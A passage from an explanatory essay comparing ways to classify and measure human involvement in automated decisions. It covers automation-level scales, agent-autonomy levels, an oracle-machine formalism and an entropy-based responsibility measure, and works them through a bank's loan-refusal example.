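8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
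10. It acts and ignores the person.

A loan decision is at level 4 when the officer sees "refuse" on his screen and writes the refusal letter himself. It is at level 5 when he clicks "confirm" to send the letter, and at level 6 when the letter goes out after an hour unless he stops it.

The idea of intermediate levels took time to spread. Two decades later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) still described the traditional approach as giving each task to either the person or the machine. It presented intermediate levels as a newer way to keep operators involved so they would know what was going on.

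The scale tracks who starts an action and what the operator learns about it, not how well the operator thinks. An officer who studies the file for half an hour before clicking "confirm" and one who clicks after four seconds are therefore both at level 5. The scale also leaves out the applicant. Its "person" is the one working with the machine, and in an underwater search there is usually nobody else to consider. An automatic refusal that the applicant can appeal may therefore be at the same level as one that she can't.

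Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of the work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

The four scales distinguish cases that a single scale would treat as the same. An officer who relies on a search engine for news of the employer but does everything else himself has high automation at the first stage and low at the other three. The caregiver assessment described earlier is close to the opposite, because a person gathered the facts and software worked out the result. With ten levels at each of four stages, there are 10,000 possible profiles, and for most pairs it isn't obvious which is more automated. The stages also leave out earlier choices, such as what to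 predict.

Other critics doubt that such models predict what people do. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study constrained, artificial situations less. The courtroom studies described earlier support this doubt, since judges used risk scores according to their own aims, which no level of automation captures.

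A single scale also wrongly implies that people always lose control when software does more, though they often do. A program that fetched the original payment records and highlighted mismatched names would automate much of the officer's work but make him better able to change a wrong result.

### Roles for the users of AI agents

More recent schemes classify AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with an agent whose user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

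At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a summary or a search query. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, asks for preferences and expert knowledge, and changes its work on request, but the user may have no way to take over. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the user at level 4 is an approver, needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve, and the user at level 5 is an observer, while the agent makes all the decisions.

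Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools and request at every level because they regard autonomy as a developer's choice rather than a by-product of ability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums may run all day unsupervised. Likewise, the small credit model can do very little, but it has a lot of autonomy when it sends refusals without human involvement.

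*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scheme's five levels to judge the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues' measure of autonomy does not fully capture human involvement, because they define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A lending agent that checked every step with a second program could therefore count as having low autonomy even if no person had seen the application.

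Levels from different schemes are also hard to compare. *Defining AI Agents* sets these five levels beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a person asks it to. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. One way to make scales comparable is to map new ones onto an old one. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though this kind of mapping also reintroduces the old scale's omissions.

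### Counting the points where a person matters

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) ask a more exact question: at how many points could a person's answer change the output? They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause partway through its work, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In their scheme, the outside source is a person.

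A question to the person is a real query only if different answers could lead to different outputs. Stopping the machine doesn't count as an output. This gives three set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring:** there are no real queries, so the person can only let the machine finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** there is more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine does further work between them.

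Their example is a program that helps a driver plan a journey. In trivial monitoring, she enters a start and a destination, gets one route, and takes it or ignores it. In endpoint action, she chooses between routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient". In involved interaction, she tells the program she wants to visit her sibling. She then answers questions about when she is travelling, what she has to bring and who is coming along, and the program may suggest a train, or a day nearer the sibling's birthday.

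If our loan officer could only stop a refusal letter from being sent, his work would be trivial monitoring. Since he can change "refuse" to "grant", his work is endpoint action. As an example of involved interaction, Chiodo and colleagues imagine a credit system that, before finishing its assessment, prompts its reviewer to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant or what could replace a missing credit history.

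Chiodo and colleagues deliberately study the simplest and the most complicated kinds of meaningful involvement and leave out most of what lies between. One case in between is a fixed list of questions, which is in theory little more than endpoint action because a designer could merge the list into a single question at the end. But merging twenty yes-or-no questions produces one choice between 1,048,576 options, which they recognise nobody could manage. Two set-ups that are equivalent in theory can therefore be very different for the person using them.

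The theory also concerns what a person could do rather than what they did, which is the subject of many disputes. Chiodo and colleagues say that the lender's role in the SCHUFA case looked like endpoint action but was really trivial monitoring because, as they read the case, its staff considered only the score. By their own definition, though, a query is real if a different answer would have changed the output, however little thought went into the answer. An employee who could have granted the loan was therefore at an endpoint, as is our four-second officer.

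Endpoint action can fail for lack of information as well as lack of thought. One of their cases is the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral, where nothing could happen without people who knew too little to use that power well. The alarm system sent a message reading "fire" to a monitoring office without specifying exactly where. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, telephoned a guard to go and look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the adjacent building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

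### Does more involvement make a decision harder to explain?

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it lets people bring in their values and notice problems early. They also claim that it has an unavoidable cost:

1. Each real query adds paths that the process could take.
2. The more paths there are, the harder it is to predict the output.
3. Predicting what will happen is the same as explaining what has happened.
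4. So greater involvement makes the result harder to explain, and it becomes harder to say who was responsible for a failure.

In their argument, explainability and the attribution of responsibility both get worse as the person becomes more involved, while the person's influence increases. This supports a trade-off between influence and the ability to trace it. Their abstract instead describes a trade-off between explainability and the attribution of responsibility, which suggests that a designer could get more of one by giving up some of the other.

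The third premise is doubtful. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess from the opening move, but a written record lets anyone follow it afterwards. A bank could likewise log every question its system asked and every answer the officer gave. Chiodo and colleagues reply that a log may not be enough, because each answer affected the later questions and each question affected how the officer saw the case. Similarly, chess players can agree on every move of a game and still disagree about which one lost it. If the bank changed the officer's third answer and ran the software again, the fourth question might be new, and someone would have to guess how the officer would have answered it.

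Human involvement can make causes harder to separate, but how much harder depends on the process. Five largely unrelated questions may cause no trouble. The questions can also help with the explanation, since they show what the software was considering before it finished, and Chiodo and colleagues count this as an advantage. They would be cautious about making a reviewer solely liable under any of the three set-ups, and they don't conclude that the person should take the blame when causes are hard to separate. They mention a British approach to asbestos cases, in which employers who had each increased the risk shared the damages in proportion to the exposure.

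### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number between 0 and 1 instead of a set of levels. It measures what they call causal responsibility, the person's own average contribution to the outcome over many cases, rather than blame or the duties in a job description.

The number depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

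*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. An officer who refuses half of all applicants has an entropy of 1, the most that a choice between two options can have. If he refuses one in ten, the entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47, because someone who guessed "grant" every time would usually be right. If he refuses everyone, it is 0.

Let *X* be the officer's action and *Y* the system's advice. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about his action that remains, on average, once the advice is known. In the simplest case, the human share is

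*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Suppose the system advises refusal half the time and the officer agrees with 90% of its refusals and 90% of its approvals. He then refuses half of all applicants, so *H*(*X*) is 1. Someone who predicts his action from the advice will be wrong one time in ten, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) and the human share are both 0.47. If he agrees 99% of the time, the share is 0.08. A share of 0.47 means that 47% of the uncertainty about his action remains once the advice is known, not that he decides 47 cases in every 100. He departs from the advice in only ten, but nobody can tell from the advice which ten.

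The remaining uncertainty can also be worked out from the joint entropy *H*(*X*,*Y*), the uncertainty about the action and the advice taken together:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*).

The 2018 paper gives this identity correctly, but *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) subtract *H*(*X*) instead of *H*(*Y*), apparently by mistake. This makes no difference in the example above, where *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both 1. But if the system advises refusing 50 of 100 applicants and the officer refuses only 10, all from those 50, then *H*(*X*,*Y*) is 1.36, *H*(*Y*) is 1 and *H*(*X*) is 0.47. Subtracting *H*(*Y*) gives a share of 0.36 / 0.47, or 0.77, while subtracting *H*(*X*) gives 0.89 / 0.47, or 1.90, which is impossible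 because a share can't exceed 1.

### What the number misses

An officer who ignores the file and tosses a coin has a human share of 1, because the result of the toss doesn't depend on the system's advice. An officer who studies every file and independently reaches the system's answer 99 times in 100 has a share of 0.08. Yet by the account of judgement used so far, the second officer decided every case and the first decided none. An officer who always did the opposite of what the system advised would have a share of 0, although he would not be deferring to it.

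Douer and Meyer could defend the low figure for the careful officer because it measures his unique contribution, and outcomes would hardly change if the bank replaced him with the system. That is useful for a bank to know, but it doesn't show whether anyone judged the cases.

The Dane County trial shows how much this matters with real decisions. Using the counts given earlier, the formula gives a human share of 0.83 for the cases in which the judge saw the assessment and 0.91 for those in which he didn't. But an assessment he never saw can't have influenced him, so his true share in those cases was 1. The drop from 0.91 to 0.83 is a better guide to the effect of the advice than either figure alone.

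The general version of the formula counts all the information the person gets through the system, not only its advice, which can make the share even stranger. Suppose an officer learned everything about an applicant from a program's digest and always made the same decision from the same digest. Anyone who knew the digest could predict his decision, so his share would be 0 even if he had thought hard about it.

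### Able people, able systems and a dairy

In Douer and Meyer's model, the human share depends mainly on how well the person and the system can each tell one kind of case from another. The better the system, the more a sensible person relies on it. When the system's ability is more than double the person's, the human share drops below 20%. But if the person and the system's designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, the person has reason to discount even a far more accurate system, and the human share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The Virginia judges who thought that young people deserved leniency were in a similar position.

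Douer and Meyer also find that, if time is ignored, it can make no difference whether a person must approve each action (level 5 on the 1978 scale) or only has the chance to veto it (level 6). Time matters a great deal in a busy office, because when an officer is called away, no letters go out if each one needs approval, but all of them go out if the officer only has a veto.

Their 2019 experiment compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students judged whether rectangles were long or short, as if checking factory goods for defects, while a light showed how an automated system had classified each one. The weaker version of the system was right 69% of the time and the stronger version 87%. The researchers made judging by eye similarly hard or easy by changing how much the long and short rectangles overlapped in length.

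| Person | System | Human share predicted | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was least accurate for people with a hard task and a good system. They contributed almost four times the model's recommended contribution. Douer and Meyer found that these people would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the system's light, so a larger human contribution can make decisions worse.

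A very small share can also be awkward because the operator's best choice may be to follow every alert. Douer and colleagues studied the control room of an Israeli dairy, where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and he presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false alert. An operator may remember filling the tank recently, and his memory is right about 90% of the time. But true alerts are so much more common that even when he thinks the tank is full, it is empty in 99.8% of cases. Checking an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in lost time, while flushing a full one costs about 5,040. On average, checking therefore wastes 748 shekels and flushing wastes 11, so he should always flush, which makes his share 0.

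The researchers described to five people at the dairy a case in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly. The other four, including the finance chief and the shift supervisor, thought he had acted wrongly and held him responsible for the loss. Five people are too few to show what managers generally think. The calculation concerns a rule for all alerts and compares only flushing and climbing up to look, whereas the supervisor was thinking of one morning when the operator could have called the colleague who had filled the tank half an hour before.

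Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the average can't determine human responsibility in a single past case, because one event has no distribution from which to calculate an entropy. They suggest asking instead how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how reasonable the action was given all the information. In their example, a system's warning alone would imply a 72% chance that something is present, what the person saw would imply 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The person supplied 79% of the information by Douer and Meyer's measure, and ignoring the warning was entirely reasonable, even though the warning turned out to be right.

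### Six ways to handle the loan

No single number covers everything people want to know about a decision mode, so the table compares six ways of handling our applicant's loan on several questions. For simplicity, only the fifth allows an appeal. The officer who only confirms has the authority to override the system but never reads the file.

| Mode | Who set the aim? | Who chose the information? | Who weighed the case? | Who could have changed the result? | Who can give reasons? | Who can correct errors? |
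|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | Managers | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officer, if he notices them |
| Officer with web search | Managers | Officer and search engine | Officer | Officer | Officer, but not for what the search left out | Officer, but he can't see omissions |
| Officer with a score | Managers and agency | Officer, with the agency's score added | Officer, after the model had weighed some facts | Officer | Officer for the decision, agency for the score | Officer, if he notices them |
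| Officer who only confirms | Managers and agency | Agency | Nobody | Officer | Agency, for the score only | Officer, but he doesn't look |
| Automatic with appeal | Managers and agency | Agency, then applicant and reviewer | Reviewer, if she appeals | Reviewer, if she appeals | Agency for the score, reviewer after an appeal | Reviewer, once she points them out |
| Automatic without appeal | Managers and agency | Agency | Nobody | Nobody | Agency, for the score only | Nobody, for this application |

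The answers about who set the aim hardly vary across the six modes. People set it in every mode, but the person who handled the case never did. If a decision counted as human whenever people chose its purpose, all six modes would be human, including the last.

The modes can be compared on the other questions by how much a person handling the particular case did. One mode ranks above another if a person did at least as much on every question and more on at least one. From highest to lowest, the order is the officer alone, the officer with a score, the officer who only confirms, and automatic refusal without appeal.

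The officer with web search doesn't fit on that line. He did all the weighing himself, whereas the officer with a score started from a model's weighing of the facts. But the search engine limited what he read, which a score doesn't do. Since neither mode ranks higher on every question, the modes form a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

Automatic refusal with appeal is even harder to place. It ranks above automatic refusal without appeal, but it has no settled ranking against any of the modes that involve an officer, including the one where the officer decides alone. That officer considers every applicant, but if the missed payment looks genuine to him, our applicant has no chance to tell him that it belongs to someone else.

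The schemes described above can put two of these modes in opposite orders. Suppose that software refuses 40 of 100 applicants and that 8 of the refusals rest on mistaken records (these figures are invented). If an officer confirms all 40, the process is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the software sends the refusals itself and then reports them to the bank, the process is at level 7, which is more automated. Suppose also that, in this second process, four of the eight wrongly refused applicants appeal and a reviewer grants three of them loans. The human share is then 0.16, compared with 0 for the officer who confirms everything. The officer's mode is therefore more human than the process with appeals when measured by level, but less human when measured by human share.

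### When one order is good enough

A bank could rank the modes by scoring each on every question and adding the scores, but the ranking would depend on how much weight each question gets. Suppose it used only two questions, whether a person could have changed the result and whether a person weighed the case. The officer who only confirms would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Automatic refusal with appeal would score 0.5 on each, since only some applicants appeal. If the first question has a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are *w* and 0.5, so the confirming officer ranks higher only if *w* is above 0.5. The bank would have to choose *w* itself, because nothing about the two processes determines what it should be.

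Adding up marks also lets a strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. This is reasonable for some purposes, but if the question is whether anyone judged the case, having authority to override the system can't make up for never opening the file. Adding up the marks of replacement described earlier would be just as misleading.

A single ranking is still good enough when only one thing varies. If all of a bank's officers use the same model, files and rules, a manager can rank their work by how many planted errors they catch. Sheridan and Verplank's scale works tolerably well for the same reason when one operator and one vehicle serve the same purpose and the designer only needs to decide which acts first.

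A continuum is also good enough for comparing two modes when one does at least as well as the other on every question, because then the weights don't matter. For example, letting people appeal an automatic refusal gives them a larger part in the process, however anyone weights the six questions. A bank could add appeals to any of the other modes too, so using an officer and allowing appeals are separate choices, although a list that runs from "human" to "automatic" makes them look like alternatives.

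For some purposes, one question matters most when comparing decision modes. An applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment mainly needs someone who can correct it, so an automatic system with a quick and competent appeal could be better for her than a conscientious officer she can't reach. An applicant whose file is accurate, but who wants the bank to consider why she missed a payment, needs someone to weigh her case, so she would rank the officer above the automatic system.
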